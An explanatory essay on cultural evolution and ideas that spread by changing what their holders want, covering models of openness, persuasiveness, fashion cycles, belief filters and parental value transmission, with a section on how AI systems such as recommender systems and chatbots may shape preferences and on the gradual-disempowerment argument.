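# Ideas that spread by changing what their holders want, and how AI affects them

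## What it means for an idea to change what people want

People learn most of what they believe, value and know how to do from other people. What they learn changes over time, and researchers call this change cultural evolution. Some ideas spread because they satisfy wants people already have. A recipe for Black Forest cake spreads because people like cake. Someone eats a slice, asks for the recipe and bakes one, and their tastes stay much the same. A religious creed can also spread this way, by offering comfort and company to people who lack them. But its converts may also learn to want to convert others, and so go looking for them, which gives the creed an advantage that a cake recipe doesn't have.

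The process has three parts. Variation means people hold different versions of a thing. Transmission means they pass versions on, by teaching, talking or letting others watch. Selection means some versions become more common because more people adopt them. Jan Kulveit (2026), in *Why You Don’t Believe in Xhosa Prophecies*, uses cake as an example. There are many recipes, cooks pass them on, and now that people share pictures of their food, cakes that photograph well may be becoming more common. Almost anything can pass from person to person this way. Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, includes beliefs, attitudes, skills, norms, languages and institutional rules.

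An idea that spreads can also be a preference, meaning something a person wants or values rather than believes. Enquist, Jansson and colleagues (2024), in *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution*, modelled this mathematically, with a trendy jacket as one illustration. Someone who sees the jacket on a stranger can't copy it on the spot, but picks up the wish for one. They later buy or make the jacket, and other people see it on them. In the model, nobody acquires the wish unless jackets are on display, and nobody gets a jacket without first having the wish. With settings invented for the example rather than taken from data, about 55% of the population ends up with both the wish and the jacket, and another 15% with only the wish. Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2012), in *The Logic of Fashion Cycles*, compared models with data on fashions. A model in which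 people copy one another's preferences fitted the data better than a model without preferences and a model in which people copy those of high status. They acknowledge that a more elaborate status model might fit better still.

A preference-changing idea is one that changes its holder's preferences in ways that help the idea last or spread. A holder is whoever has adopted the idea, usually a person but sometimes a group or an AI system.

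### Success for the idea, success for the holder

Cultural fitness is the average number of new holders an idea gains per present holder, after losses, over a set period. Ramsey and De Block (2015) argue in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?* that fitness can be counted over time, as biologists often do, in reply to the objection that culture has no clear generations to count by. They also argue for counting the people who adopt an idea rather than the copies of it. Otherwise, a T-shirt design would count as very fit just because one man photocopied it a hundred times a day for a year.

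Biological fitness, roughly the number of surviving offspring a person leaves, is a separate matter, and the two can conflict. Ramsey and De Block mention celibacy, which many people have adopted even though it leaves them no offspring. Nettle (2020) gives a less extreme case in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*. Where winning prestige competes with raising children, the people others most want to imitate will tend to have fewer children, and imitating them then lowers average biological fitness.

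The holder's own interests are a third, separate matter. Someone with a prestigious career and no children has done poorly by the biological measure but may be living exactly as they want. Interests are also the hardest of the three to determine when an idea has changed what the person wants, because almost any conversion looks like a benefit when judged by the new wants. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) accept in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people's preferences may be largely a product of their culture, but hold that one can still ask how a cultural pattern affects their welfare. That seems right for the more obvious harms, such as hunger, illness and debt, which are bad under nearly any set of values. The question is less helpful when an idea changes how much someone cares about, say, privacy.

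Changing what a person wants doesn't make an idea harmful, either. A child whose teacher gets her to love the piano comes to want practice, an audience and perhaps one day pupils. Those wants all keep piano playing alive, and most people would call her lucky. Many ideas both help and harm the people who hold them. Kulveit and colleagues think that even very persistent harmful patterns usually survive by giving people something in return.

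None of this requires anyone to intend it. Suppose two congregations teach nearly the same doctrine, but the preacher in one dwells on the duty to bring in neighbours. Fifty years later, that version of the doctrine probably has more followers, though the preacher may only have needed something to preach about on Sunday. People do sometimes design messages to recruit, but selection would favour the recruiting version either way.

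### Four ways a changed preference can help

Heylighen (1998), in *What makes a meme successful?*, offers a simple way to see where a changed preference does its work. ("Meme" is Richard Dawkins's word for a unit of culture that people copy from one another.) Heylighen divides the spread of an idea into four stages and multiplies them:

F = A × R × E × T

A is the share of encounters in which someone takes up the idea, R is the share of those people who retain it, E is the number of times each of them expresses it, and T is the number of copies of each expression that reach potential new holders. The idea spreads if F is above 1. The break-even point for cultural fitness, as defined above, is 0 instead of 1 because it includes only the net gain, while F includes everyone who holds the idea at the end of a step. Because the terms multiply, F doubles if holders express the idea twice as often,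 and an idea that fails completely at any one stage doesn't spread.

People who hold an idea may come to want to keep it. Prayer, meditation and repetition are all ways to rehearse it, and someone who values being a believer, as well as thinking the belief is true, has a reason to keep rehearsing, which raises R.

They may come to want to spread it, which raises E and T. Missionary work is the obvious case.

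They may also stop wanting to hear from anyone else. Heylighen calls this intolerance and assigns it to R, since an idea lasts longer when its holder won't consider rival ideas. The belief that newspapers lie and an unwillingness to read them tend to occur together, but strictly only the unwillingness is a preference. It probably does more than the belief to preserve the idea, because it keeps the holder from finding out whether the belief was right. Modellers have written separate equations for this route, which depends on how readily people copy one another at all.

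Finally, holders may give the idea resources, such as time, money for buildings and printing, or children who grow up with it. Nothing on Heylighen's list matches this exactly, but the closest item is "publicity", the effort holders put into broad distribution.

The formula is a good checklist of places to look, but little more. Heylighen says no method exists for working out the four numbers from an idea's characteristics, and Mesoudi concludes that memetics, the field the formula belongs to, never produced a meaningful research programme.

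### Why keeping holders can beat winning them

Retention, the share of holders who still hold an idea after a set period, is easy to underrate. For example, two ideas might each start with 1,000 holders. Idea A gains new holders quickly and loses them just as quickly. Idea B gains them a little more slowly, but people who adopt it come to want to keep it.

| | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| New holders per month, as a share of present holders | 10% | 8% |
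| Holders lost per month | 10% | 2% |
| Cultural fitness per month | 0 | 0.06 |
| Holders after 60 months | 1,000 | about 33,000 |
| Original holders who never left | about 2 | about 300 |

The number of people who hold B grows by 6% a month, so after 60 months it is about 33 times as large. If they left at A's rate instead, B would shrink by 2% a month and end with about 300 holders. So B grows only because its holders tend to stay. A ranking based on how fast each idea attracts newcomers would put A first.

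These calculations hold only while both ideas are rare. Once a large share of the population holds B, its recruiters often meet people who have already joined. If the recruitment rate falls in proportion to the share of people still outside, B levels off at 75% of the population. At that point a quarter of the population is still outside, so the recruitment rate has fallen from 8% to 2%, which is just enough to replace those who leave.

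Nettle makes the same point with populist policies that appeal at first but don't hold up under sustained argument. Whether such a policy counts as fit depends on whether one measures how readily people adopt it or how reluctant they are to abandon it. In *Repeated learning makes cultural evolution unique*, Strimling, Enquist and Eriksson (2009) add that people can drop an idea and take it up again, whereas they inherit their genes only once. A single index can predict which ideas win in the long run if people have many chances to learn. With few chances, such an index may be logically impossible, because an idea can tie with each of two rivals while one of those rivals beats the other.

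Ramsey and De Block answer that biology has the same problem and that biologists use the concept of fitness anyway. Douglas fir might coexist stably with hemlock in one forest and with spruce in another, but a forester could not infer from this how hemlock and spruce would fare together. On that view, a figure for cultural fitness is usable, but it applies only to one population, one period and one set of competitors.

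### Three tests

We can't tell from the 2% in the table why B's holders stay. They might stay because the idea changed what they want, because it is useful, or because they would lose their friends if they left. Three questions distinguish ideas that change what people want from ideas that only seem to. We can illustrate them with a church whose members give away a tenth of their income.

1. Did preferences change? Members may give because the congregation is watching, or because they believe that giving brings good fortune. In either case they could want just what they always wanted.
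2. Did the idea cause the change? Generous people may be the ones who join. Sorting this out takes measurements from before and after, a decent comparison group or, best of all, random assignment.
3. Did the change help the idea spread or last? The money might pay for missionaries. It might also go on famine relief abroad and bring in nobody.

The third question is the one that researchers can most easily believe they have answered when they haven't. Nettle shows why with the Price equation, an accounting identity that splits any change in a population's average into two parts:

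w̄Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E<sub>w</sub>(Δz)

Let z be how strongly each person wants converts and w the number of people each one influences, with w̄ the average of w and Δz̄ the change in the average of z. The covariance term measures selection and is positive if the people who most want converts also influence the most others. The last term is the average difference in z between learners and those they learned from, weighted by influence, and it includes any changes people make as they learn.

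Nettle ran three simulations of 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each singer learning from five in the generation before. Songs grew simpler at nearly the same rate in all three. In one, selection simplified them, because singers of simple songs attracted more learners. In another, learners chose their teachers at random, and songs simplified because learners smoothed over the parts they forgot. In the third, singers of complicated songs attracted more learners, but songs still simplified because forgetting outweighed selection. A growing wish for converts across a whole society would be just as ambiguous. The wish might be spreading the creed, or it might be a by-product of something else that was changing the people in that society.

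### Where AI comes in

For most of history only people produced ideas, passed them on and chose among them. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) argues that intelligent machines now take part in all three. The title refers to culture that machines mediate or generate.

Their best-documented case of variation is the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, in part with a move that it estimated a human had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing. The quality of professional play, as scored by a later program, had barely improved since 1950. It rose sharply after the match, and players also began making moves that neither earlier humans nor AlphaGo had made. Chatbots such as ChatGPT affect transmission, because they learn from a vast body of human writing and then explain, teach and summarise it to other people, along with some of its biases.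 Recommender systems, the software that chooses and orders what each user sees, affect selection by influencing what and whom people learn from. People also exert selection on AI when they choose which products to use and rate chatbots' answers during training.

Brinkmann and colleagues wrote in 2023 that recommender systems had so far shaped preferences mostly implicitly, by choosing what to show first. They forecast that chatbots might add explicit persuasion through argument, but they called their whole summary of machines' possible effects "tentative conjectures" and named measurement as a major open problem. Research on "filter bubbles" first treated the algorithm as the decisive cause and later attributed much of the effect to users' own choices. The second test applies here too, and it is unusually hard to pass with recommender systems because the software and the user respond to each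 other.

Much thinking about how people might keep control of a world full of capable AI relies on their keeping wealth and votes. Money gets people what they want from firms, and votes push governments towards what voters want. Kulveit worries that if something has already changed what people want, money and votes will serve the new wants just as well. In that case, Kulveit writes, "it doesn't help that you have economic power, political power, or the vote". On this account, the Xhosa who killed their own cattle in the 1850s because of a prophecy would have voted to do it. *Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) extends the point to consumer boycotts and public consultations. These also depend on people noticing that something has gone wrong, but someone whose values have drifted may not feel any loss.

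One reader who replied to Kulveit's essay agreed that many people will use their resources badly by their own standards, but doubted that this would be a new kind of crisis. People already do this, and the reader thought AI-made culture would change only the degree. The objection has some merit, but it doesn't address the case in which what nearly everyone wants shifts the same way at once.

If an idea captures a tenth of the electorate, the other nine tenths can still outvote its holders. Votes and money stop protecting people only when most of them come to want the same harmful thing before the rest can react, so the argument depends on that case. Whether any idea can do that, with or without AI behind it, is a question of fact that people can investigate. Sahoo is probably right that people may not notice such a drift in themselves, but repeating a survey that the same people answered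 five years earlier would reveal it.

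## Models of ideas that control how readily people copy one another

The wish to stop listening to other people has to be modelled with its own mathematics, because it affects how every idea spreads, including itself. If a teenager persuades her friends to ignore adults, that attitude then affects what they learn and from whom. Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2014), in *Regulatory Traits*, define a regulatory trait as anything people learn from one another that also affects how they learn. Parents pass one on when they teach a child to learn from schoolteachers. Genetics has few equivalents. Some species have genes that determine whether they reproduce sexually, but mostly the genes in a population change without changing the rules of inheritance.

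The basic result dates back to *Cultural evolution developing its own rules* (2006), in which Ghirlanda, Enquist and Nakamaru asked whether culture could take any path at all if genes had no influence on it. They modelled a population whose members could copy one another's traits, and found that the members quickly became harder to influence and better at influencing others.

### Why average openness falls

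A person's openness, p, is the probability that they change after meeting someone else. Suppose Ann has an openness of 0.2 and Ben has 0.8, and each copies the other's openness with a probability equal to their own. The expected changes are:

- Ann: 0.2 × (0.8 − 0.2) = +0.12
- Ben: 0.8 × (0.2 − 0.8) = −0.48
- Average of the two: (0.12 − 0.48) / 2 = −0.18

Ann's openness starts at 0.2 and Ben's at 0.8, an average of 0.50. After one meeting, the expected average is 0.32. Ann needn't be any better at arguing than Ben for this to happen. Ben is more likely to change his mind, and his openness is one of the things that can change. If the two decide independently, there is a 64% chance that only Ben copies, which leaves both at 0.2, and a 4% chance that only Ann does, which leaves both at 0.8.

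When two people meet, the expected fall in their average openness is half the square of the difference in their openness. This fall is zero if they are equally open and positive otherwise. If everyone in a large population meets one random person per round, average openness falls each round by the variance in openness, a standard measure of how much people differ. If openness starts spread evenly between 0 and 1, the first round lowers the average from 0.50 to about 0.42.

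Openness would stop falling once everyone was equally open, but new differences keep it falling. In simulations for Acerbi, Ghirlanda and Enquist's *Regulatory Traits in Cultural Evolution*, 100 people met in random pairs, and each person had a 1% chance at each step of being given a random new level of openness. The population still moved quickly towards refusing to copy anybody, because an open person keeps changing until they happen to copy someone closed, and then stops.

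### Talking more and listening less

The same reasoning gives the opposite result for persuasiveness, the probability of causing someone else to change. If Ann's persuasiveness is 0.2 and Ben's is 0.8, Ann now moves further than Ben, and the pair's average rises by 0.18.

People can also learn how many others to listen to and how many to talk to. Acerbi and colleagues assume that someone who copies another person adopts that person's whole list of people worth listening to, or worth talking to. The table gives results for a population of 100 in which people copy whenever they have the chance.

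| What people learn | Example pair | Expected change in the pair's average |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.2 and 0.8 | −0.18 |
| Persuasiveness | 0.2 and 0.8 | +0.18 |
| How many people to listen to | 10 and 50 | −8 |
| How many people to address | 10 and 50 | +8 |

Someone who listens to 50 people has five times as many chances to pick up a new list of people to listen to as someone who listens to 10, so long lists turn into short ones more often than the reverse. When the lists are of people to address, those who address 50 others are copied more. A convert who wants to convert everybody is an extreme case of this, and Acerbi and colleagues suggest that the result also applies to organisations such as religions and political parties.

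Whether it helps more to be persuasive or to be closed depends on how long people live. In *The Sometimes Evitable Route to Conservatism and Persuasiveness* (2010), Ghirlanda, Acerbi and colleagues calculate how many people copy someone with openness p and persuasiveness q before that person changes. The number is Pq/(pQ), where P and Q are the population averages. When both averages are 0.5, an average person is copied by one other person, which is break-even. Perfect persuasiveness only doubles that number, while cutting openness to 0.05 raises it to 10, because the person then goes ten times as long without changing.

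That formula leaves out death, which limits how long anyone can hold an idea. Enquist and colleagues add a rate β at which people die and are replaced by newborns without the trait. If ordinary people convert one another at rate p₀, a trait that makes its holders more persuasive lasts only if it raises their rate above p₀ + β. A trait that makes its holders harder to sway lasts only if it lowers the rate at which they give it up below p₀ − β. In either case, the share of people who end up with the trait is 1 − β/d, where d is the difference between the two rates.

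Suppose β is 0.02 and p₀ is 0.05. An attitude that cuts the copying rate to 0.01 ends up with half the population, while one that cuts it to 0.04 dies out because it doesn't keep enough holders to make up for those who die. Among competing attitudes of this kind, the most closed one wins. Enquist and colleagues conclude that persuasive traits are probably the stronger force overall, since they can also sustain other traits that would vanish by themselves. For example, a willingness to learn tends to disappear alone, but it can last among people who also pick up a trait that makes others copy them.

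### Copying only one's own group

People choose whom to learn from based on traits such as class, ethnicity and sex. Acerbi and colleagues model what happens when some people copy everyone and others copy only members of their own group.

Suppose there are two groups of 50, and 10 people in each follow the own-group rule. In the first group, the 40 people who copy everyone can pick up the rule from any of its 20 followers across both groups, which makes 800 possible pairings. The group's 10 followers can lose the rule only by copying one of those 40 people, which makes 400. Gains outnumber losses by two to one, and the expected number of followers rises until everyone follows the rule.

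Within each group, the rule's gains and losses cancel exactly. Its whole advantage comes from people who learn it from outsiders and then stop learning from outsiders. If nobody outside a group follows the rule, the rule's expected share within that group doesn't change.

This model includes no hostility, no competition for land, and no benefit to anyone from sticking together. It is therefore a good reason not to assume that a widespread bias must once have served some purpose. It is weak evidence about where real biases come from, because the causes it leaves out do exist, and Acerbi and colleagues claim only that regulatory traits plausibly play some part.

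Not all learned attitudes to copying move steadily in one direction. Acerbi and colleagues also simulated people who either follow the majority or avoid it, and who can learn either attitude from others. When most people avoid the majority, conformists start avoiding it too because most people do, while some of those already avoiding it become conformists because conformists are rare. The proportions of the two groups swing back and forth without settling.

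### Why people don't end up completely closed

People do go on learning from one another, and Ghirlanda and colleagues said from the start that their predictions were too extreme. Acerbi, Enquist and Ghirlanda (2009) argued in *Cultural evolution and individual development of openness and conservatism* that the earlier work had left out a constraint, which is that people who learn nothing have nothing to pass on. A man who stops learning from others at ten may keep his opinions for life, but few people will want to copy him.

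The first model treats each person as either open or closed, and either effective or ineffective at passing things on. Everyone is born open and ineffective and has to learn to be effective. This requirement alone doesn't keep people open. With 100 encounters in an average lifetime, and a 50% chance that an attempt to copy succeeds, 46% of people end up effective and closed and only 4% effective and open. One lesson makes someone effective, and soon after that they become closed by copying somebody who is.

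The fuller model has up to 50 features, such as clothes, opinions or ways of playing music, and each person also has a preference for each feature. The probability that a learner copies a demonstrator is

P = (1/M) × Σ pᵢqᵢ

where M is the number of features, pᵢ is how much the learner likes feature i, and qᵢ is how strongly the demonstrator displays it. Both run from 0 to 1. If there are ten features and the demonstrator fully displays five of them, a learner who loves everything copies with probability 0.5, and one who cares for only two of the five copies with probability 0.2. Newborns love everything and display nothing.

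A learner who copies someone can take on that person's preferences as well as their features, including ones unrelated to what attracted the learner. Acerbi and colleagues mention a pop star whose clothes people imitate because they admire the music. In the same way, a fan could pick up the star's indifference to what other people wear.

The demonstrators who pass on the most have many features and few strong preferences. Their features attract learners, and because their preferences are weak, they rarely change, so learners repeatedly see the same thing. But acquiring many features requires strong preferences at first. The demonstrators best placed to pass on ideas therefore start by learning from others and later become less open to change.

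How long people stay open to copying depends on how much there is to learn and how fast they learn it. In simulations of 100 people with ten features, the population stayed fairly open when each feature or preference had a 25% chance of being copied in a successful encounter, but closed when the chance was 50%. A newborn who takes on half of an older person's culture at once gets the low preferences along with the features, and so stops copying very early. With 50 features, the population stayed open even when learning was very efficient, because nobody could become worth copying without years of practice. When learning was extremely inefficient, people stayed willing to copy but found little to copy.

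Some facts about personality fit this account. Older people score lower on openness to experience, and personality changes more between the ages of 30 and 50 than between 50 and 70. Working memory and reasoning speed decline at a steady rate over the same years, so cognitive decline alone wouldn't explain why personality change slows. Among people of the same age, those who are more open also tend to have more education. But all of this was known before the model, and genes or changing family duties might explain much of it. Acerbi and colleagues knew of no data that bore directly on their main prediction, that societies with more culture to learn stay more open.

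If the model is roughly right, an idea that closes its holders' minds too early makes them worse at recruiting others. A sect that forbids its young converts to read anything else will keep them longer, but it may end up with few members who can hold an audience. A sect that trained its converts for ten years and discouraged doubt only afterwards would have better recruiters.

### Fashions

Copied preferences can also rise and then collapse. *The Logic of Fashion Cycles* describes four phases in the spread and decline of a trait, such as wearing purple. First, a preference for purple becomes common, usually because an influential person happens to have it and others copy that person's tastes. Second, purple clothes spread, since people who like purple readily copy those who wear it. Third, once nearly everyone wears purple, people who wear it without much liking it gain an advantage because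 they change less often. People who love purple find nearly everyone worth copying, so they keep changing, and sooner or later they copy someone who doesn't care about purple. The preference declines, and in the fourth phase people stop wearing purple too.

In the simulations, the preference changed before the trait did, by about a fifth of the trait's lifetime on average. In the single-trait version, the trait disappeared quickly if too few people wanted it, no matter how many had it at the start, for instance because of a sales promotion.

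This model fitted data on American first names from 1880 to 2006 and registrations of 154 dog breeds from 1926 to 2005 better than its rivals did. A few names and breeds become very common while most stay rare, and those that rise fast also fall fast. The model, in which people copy preferences, produces both patterns. Random copying produces only the first. A model in which people copy those of high status and drop whatever becomes common produces the second, but no name in it can stay popular for as long as Mary or John did.

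This is decent but indirect evidence. The records show what parents named their babies, not which names they liked, so nobody measured the preferences that the model assumes. Still, the mechanism implies that making people want a particular thing is an unreliable way to keep it going, because wanting it makes them easier to sway once it is widespread. A general reluctance to copy doesn't have this weakness.

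### What the models leave out

All these derivations assume that people meet at random, which may matter less than it seems. Ghirlanda and colleagues report that when Julian Xue and Andre Costopoulos placed people in a spatial structure, let them make errors, or let them change only a little at a time, openness and persuasiveness stayed within about 0.1 of the original results. Real networks are harder to model because people choose their friends partly for their opinions, and Enquist and colleagues say that networks might strengthen or weaken their results.

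Xue and Costopoulos also tried a model in which adopting a new cultural attribute resets a person's openness and persuasiveness at random. Different attributes then survived side by side. Ghirlanda and colleagues traced this to the resetting of openness. People who convert tend to be open, so a random new value usually leaves them less open, and the population fills up with people who hardly influence one another. Ghirlanda and colleagues thought this resetting suited religious conversion better than a change of clothes or diet. Researchers could test people before and after conversion to see whether they become less open.

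More seriously, these models omit the harm that can come from copying or from refusing to copy. A fisherman who won't listen to storm warnings may drown, and then he can no longer pass on his opinions. Acerbi and colleagues deliberately left out harms, benefits and genetic influences to see what copying could do alone. The models also give no special role to parents who choose which values to teach, or to self-reinforcing prestige.

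In the simplest versions, nobody can find out independently that an attitude was a mistake. Learning from experience removes holders just as death does, so the equation with deaths in it suggests how much this omission matters. Suppose that closed people never copy, and that each week an open person who meets a closed one becomes closed 10% of the time. If closed people never become open again, the closed attitude takes over completely. Now suppose that 5% of closed people each week discover for themselves that listening is worthwhile, perhaps after losing money on something a friend had warned them about. The population settles with half its members open. If 10% discover this each week, the closed attitude dies out.

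So the drift towards closed minds should be strongest on subjects where experience corrects people more slowly than other people persuade them. This is true of beliefs about the afterlife and probably of beliefs about the motives of distant politicians, but not of advice on growing tomatoes.

### Preferences that stay put and preferences that move

In *Weak content preferences stabilize culture*, Acerbi and de Courson reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a faint but steady liking usually decides where a culture ends up. Their main model has two traits, A and B. At each step, everyone looks at three other people and adopts whichever trait most of the three have. Everyone also has a small probability α of switching to A simply because they like it. If p is the share of people with A, the change in that share per step is

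(1 − p)(2p² − p + α)

If α is above 1/8, the second bracket is always positive and A takes over from any starting point. If α is below 1/8, a large majority for B can persist, because most people who look around see mostly B. When people copy a prestigious few instead of the majority, A always takes over, and it does so sooner when the few are more influential. The prestigious are no more likely to have B than anyone else, so their influence speeds up the spread of A without favouring either trait.

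Acerbi and de Courson assume that the liking for A doesn't come from other people and doesn't change over the period in question. That is reasonable for some preferences, such as their example of children who prefer pizza to boiled spinach. It seems less safe for a liking for privacy or solitude. Acerbi also co-wrote the models in which people copy preferences, and the two kinds of model are compatible because they describe different kinds of preference.

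The result is rather alarming if the preference can change. When α is 0.12, 80% of the population can hold B indefinitely, but at 0.13 everyone eventually has A. An idea that made people slightly fonder of A could therefore change the whole culture, though for a long time beforehand little would seem to change.

The change in preference needn't be permanent. If α goes back to 0.12 after A has passed 30% of the population, A still takes over. If the preference for A disappears once more than half the population has it, A still takes over through conformity alone, even though nobody especially wants it by then.

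The figure of 1/8 depends on this model's assumptions of three neighbours and strict majorities, so it shouldn't be expected to hold in real populations. The model also gives everyone the same preference. An idea that made half the population fonder of A and the other half fonder of B would have a much less predictable effect. The fashion simulations suggest that copied preferences often fade by themselves, so a push towards A would have to last long enough to get it past the tipping point.

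### Old ideas as filters for new ones

People mostly refuse ideas that don't fit with what they already think, and recent work has concentrated on this selective refusal. In *Modelling Cultural Systems and Selective Filters*, Jansson, Aguilar and colleagues simulated 100 people choosing among 100,000 possible traits, with every pair of traits either compatible or incompatible. Each person gives a new trait a score s, from −1 to 1, equal to its average compatibility with the traits they already have. They then copy the trait with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−10s</sup>), so the chance of copying is 50% at a score of 0, 88% at 0.2, and 12% at −0.2.

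Even when most of the available traits clashed, the simulated people ended up with collections that were more compatible than not. They also had fewer traits and resembled one another more than people who copied without a filter. The traits they picked up early were enough to make them reject many later ones, even though nobody had learned to distrust new ideas in general.

People can't always judge whether a claim fits what they already believe, and they often judge the speaker instead. In *The emergence of polarised groups through source filtering*, Jansson and Hattiangadi (2025) modelled people who trust a source to the extent that its beliefs are consistent with their own. The population quickly split into two opposed groups, each with a bundle of initially unconnected beliefs. If one belief in a bundle had good evidence, the others gained from its success. Recommender systems that suggest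 what similar users liked work similarly. In Stockholm University's *Polarization* (2026), Jansson offers the model as "a possible explanation" of how these systems might reinforce polarisation.

Strictly, this is a model of beliefs. People could sort themselves into two camps this way without changing what they want, and the groups would then fail the test of whether preferences changed. *Emergence of Stereotypes and Affective Polarization from Belief Network Dynamics* (2026) comes closer to modeling a change in preferences. People in its model learn from others and also adjust their beliefs to make them more consistent, and a shared group identity can then lead them to share preferences about things unrelated to the group. The paper also describes a belief that protects other beliefs unusually well. People who think their opponents are malevolent tend to hear a counterargument as a trick,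 so a good argument may persuade them no more than a bad one.

In *The dynamics of cultural systems*, Jansson (2026) counts goals among the filters. Someone who has learned to want to be a writer notices different things for years afterwards and looks for whatever serves that aim. Some ideas also change how much consistency a person demands. Training in critical thinking makes people stricter about contradictions. Believing that "God works in mysterious ways" makes people more tolerant of them, so a creed that includes this idea can survive much contrary evidence.

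Jansson also describes one of the few tests of filtering against real changes of opinion. In the United States, both liberals and conservatives have become more liberal on moral questions such as gay marriage and corporal punishment. Arguments from care and fairness sway both groups, while arguments from authority, loyalty and purity sway only conservatives. The more strongly arguments from care and fairness supported a position, the more public opinion moved towards it.

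This is roughly what Acerbi and de Courson would expect: a preference that nearly everyone shares sets the direction of opinion change, even in a polarised country. The evidence is a correlation across issues, so something else the liberal positions have in common might be responsible. It also doesn't show whether people's concern for care and fairness stayed constant over those decades or grew as opinions changed.

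## Models of values passed on by parents, prestige and family size

In the models so far, people copy whomever they happen to meet. But parents usually try to influence which values their children adopt. They choose schools, move house and nag, and they do more of this the more they mind their children having different values from their own. People can learn to care about this, so a value can spread partly by making parents care whether their children share it.

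### Parents who want children like themselves

In *The Economics of Cultural Transmission and the Dynamics of Preferences*, Bisin and Verdier (2001) assume that parents have "imperfect empathy", meaning that they love their children but judge the children's lives by the parents' own values. A devout mother may know that her grown son is happy spending his Sundays cycling, but she imagines how a Sunday without church would feel to her and concludes that he has lost something.

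In the basic model each parent has one child. Socialisation effort is the probability that the parent's own teaching settles the child's values, and parents pay for it in time, school fees or a move to the right neighbourhood. If the teaching doesn't take, the child copies an adult at random. Let q be the share of adults who are devout, x the effort of devout parents and y the effort of everyone else. Then

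dq/dt = q(1 − q)(x − y)

so the devout share grows whenever devout parents try harder than the others.

A devout parent's teaching matters only if the child would otherwise have copied someone who isn't devout, which has probability 1 − q. Let A be how much devout parents mind having a child who isn't devout, and B how much other parents mind having one who is. Bisin and Verdier call this "cultural intolerance", though it concerns one's own children and not the neighbours. If effort costs half its square, as in Bisin and Verdier (2023), *Advances in the Economic Theory of Cultural Transmission*, the best choices are x = A(1 − q) and y = Bq. The share stops changing when the two efforts are equal:

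A(1 − q) = Bq, so q = A/(A + B)

If A is 0.6 and B is 0.3, two thirds of the population end up devout, whatever mixture they start from.

| Devout share now | Effort of devout parents | Effort of other parents | Devout share one generation later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.03 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.15 | 53.8% |
| 66.7% | 0.20 | 0.20 | 66.7% |
| 90% | 0.06 | 0.27 | 88.1% |

When only a tenth of adults are devout, devout parents try 18 times as hard as other parents to pass on their values, because nearly everyone their children might copy has different values. The other parents make little effort because their children will probably pick up their values from other adults anyway. When 90% of adults are devout, the positions reverse. Both values survive because parents try hardest when their value is rare.

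Suppose a preacher persuades devout parents to mind the alternative 50% more, so that A rises to 0.9. The devout share rises to three quarters, even though outsiders find the creed no more attractive than before. A value that makes its holders less tolerant of the alternative raises its own share, but only while the other parents stay as they were. If B also rises to 0.9, the devout share falls to half, and all parents make more than twice the effort they made at the start.

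Most of that effort has no effect on the devout share. If every parent stopped trying when the share was two thirds, it would stay at two thirds, because children would pick adults to copy in those same proportions. Bisin and Verdier prove that whenever both kinds of parent are trying, both could cut back by the same amount without changing how the population's shares evolve, but no individual parent has a reason to cut back first.

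Leaders may gain even when their followers don't. The 2023 survey describes a model by Hauk and Mueller in which a leader's income can depend on the total effort that members make. With A at 0.6 and B at 0.3, two thirds of the population are members and each makes an effort of 0.2, for a total of about 0.13. If the leader antagonises outsiders until B reaches 0.6, membership shrinks to half the population, but each member's effort rises to 0.3. The total rises to 0.15, and the leader's income rises with it.

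### When one value takes over

Coexistence depends on parents being able to make up for an unfavourable neighbourhood. Bisin and Verdier also consider parents whose teaching works only if another adult backs it up, so teaching rare values has little effect. With the same A and B, the devout then take over completely if they start above one third of the population and disappear if they start below it. Intolerance still helps the devout by lowering the starting share they need to take over.

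It also matters whether parents know how common their values are. In a version of the model that Bisin and Verdier summarise, a minority can die out because its members overestimate their numbers and make less effort to pass on their values, while parents in the majority underestimate theirs and keep up their efforts. A creed held by most of a country could benefit from this if its followers were taught that they are few and under threat, which would change what parents believe but not what they want.

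With three camps, the centre eventually disappears if people on the left and the right each mind the opposite extreme at least twice as much as they mind the centre. This is because they then put much more effort than centrists into passing their values on to their children.

If parents judged each child's life by the child's own values, they would have no reason to favor theirs. In a companion paper, Bisin and Verdier (2001) show that preferences then stop varying across the population. Bulte and Horan (2011), in *Intergenerational transmission of preferences*, also find that only one preference survives, and that history and people's expectations determine which.

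Parents can also teach children how open to be towards other groups. Zanaj, Litina and Thill (2025), in *Economics of Cultural Change*, let young adults decide how much to mix with others and whether to switch values. Their model can end with one value, with groups that mix, or with groups that avoid each other. Tighter norms can enlarge or shrink a group, depending on how attractive its value is compared with the alternative. So the decline of openness in the earlier models isn't inevitable when parents can influence how open their children are.

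### Estimates from Italy, France and the United States

Economists can't observe A and B directly, so they have inferred them from whom people marry, how many children they have and how those children turn out. In *Marriage, Fertility, and Cultural Integration in Italy*, Bisin and Tura (2025) used records of more than 4 million marriages from 1995 to 2012, along with data on births and separations and a survey of the languages that immigrant families speak at home. They counted speaking Italian at home as a sign that parents had not passed on their culture.

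Bisin and Tura estimated that every immigrant group minded its children becoming culturally Italian, and that immigrants from North Africa and the Middle East minded more than four times as much as Europeans. Italians also minded their children adopting an immigrant culture, about twice as much if it was African or Middle Eastern as if it was European. Even so, in their model's projection, the share of unintegrated immigrants in the population fell by 75% in one generation. Latin Americans took the longest to integrate, at four generations.

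Making immigrants in the model care more about their own culture sped up integration, although the formula A/(A + B) predicts that it would slow. Raising children in the culture takes work, so marriage requires more effort from immigrants who care more, and fewer of them marry and have children. The formula leaves this out because it gives every parent exactly one child. Removing the Italians' intolerance surprisingly slowed integration, because immigrants who married Italians could then pass on more of their own culture.

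The sizes of these estimates are uncertain. Bisin and Tura assume that passing on a culture is equally hard for every group, so if Arabic is harder to keep up in Italy than Spanish, the difference is estimated as intolerance. Their marriage records also leave out couples who married abroad, and these couples may well be the most attached to their original culture.

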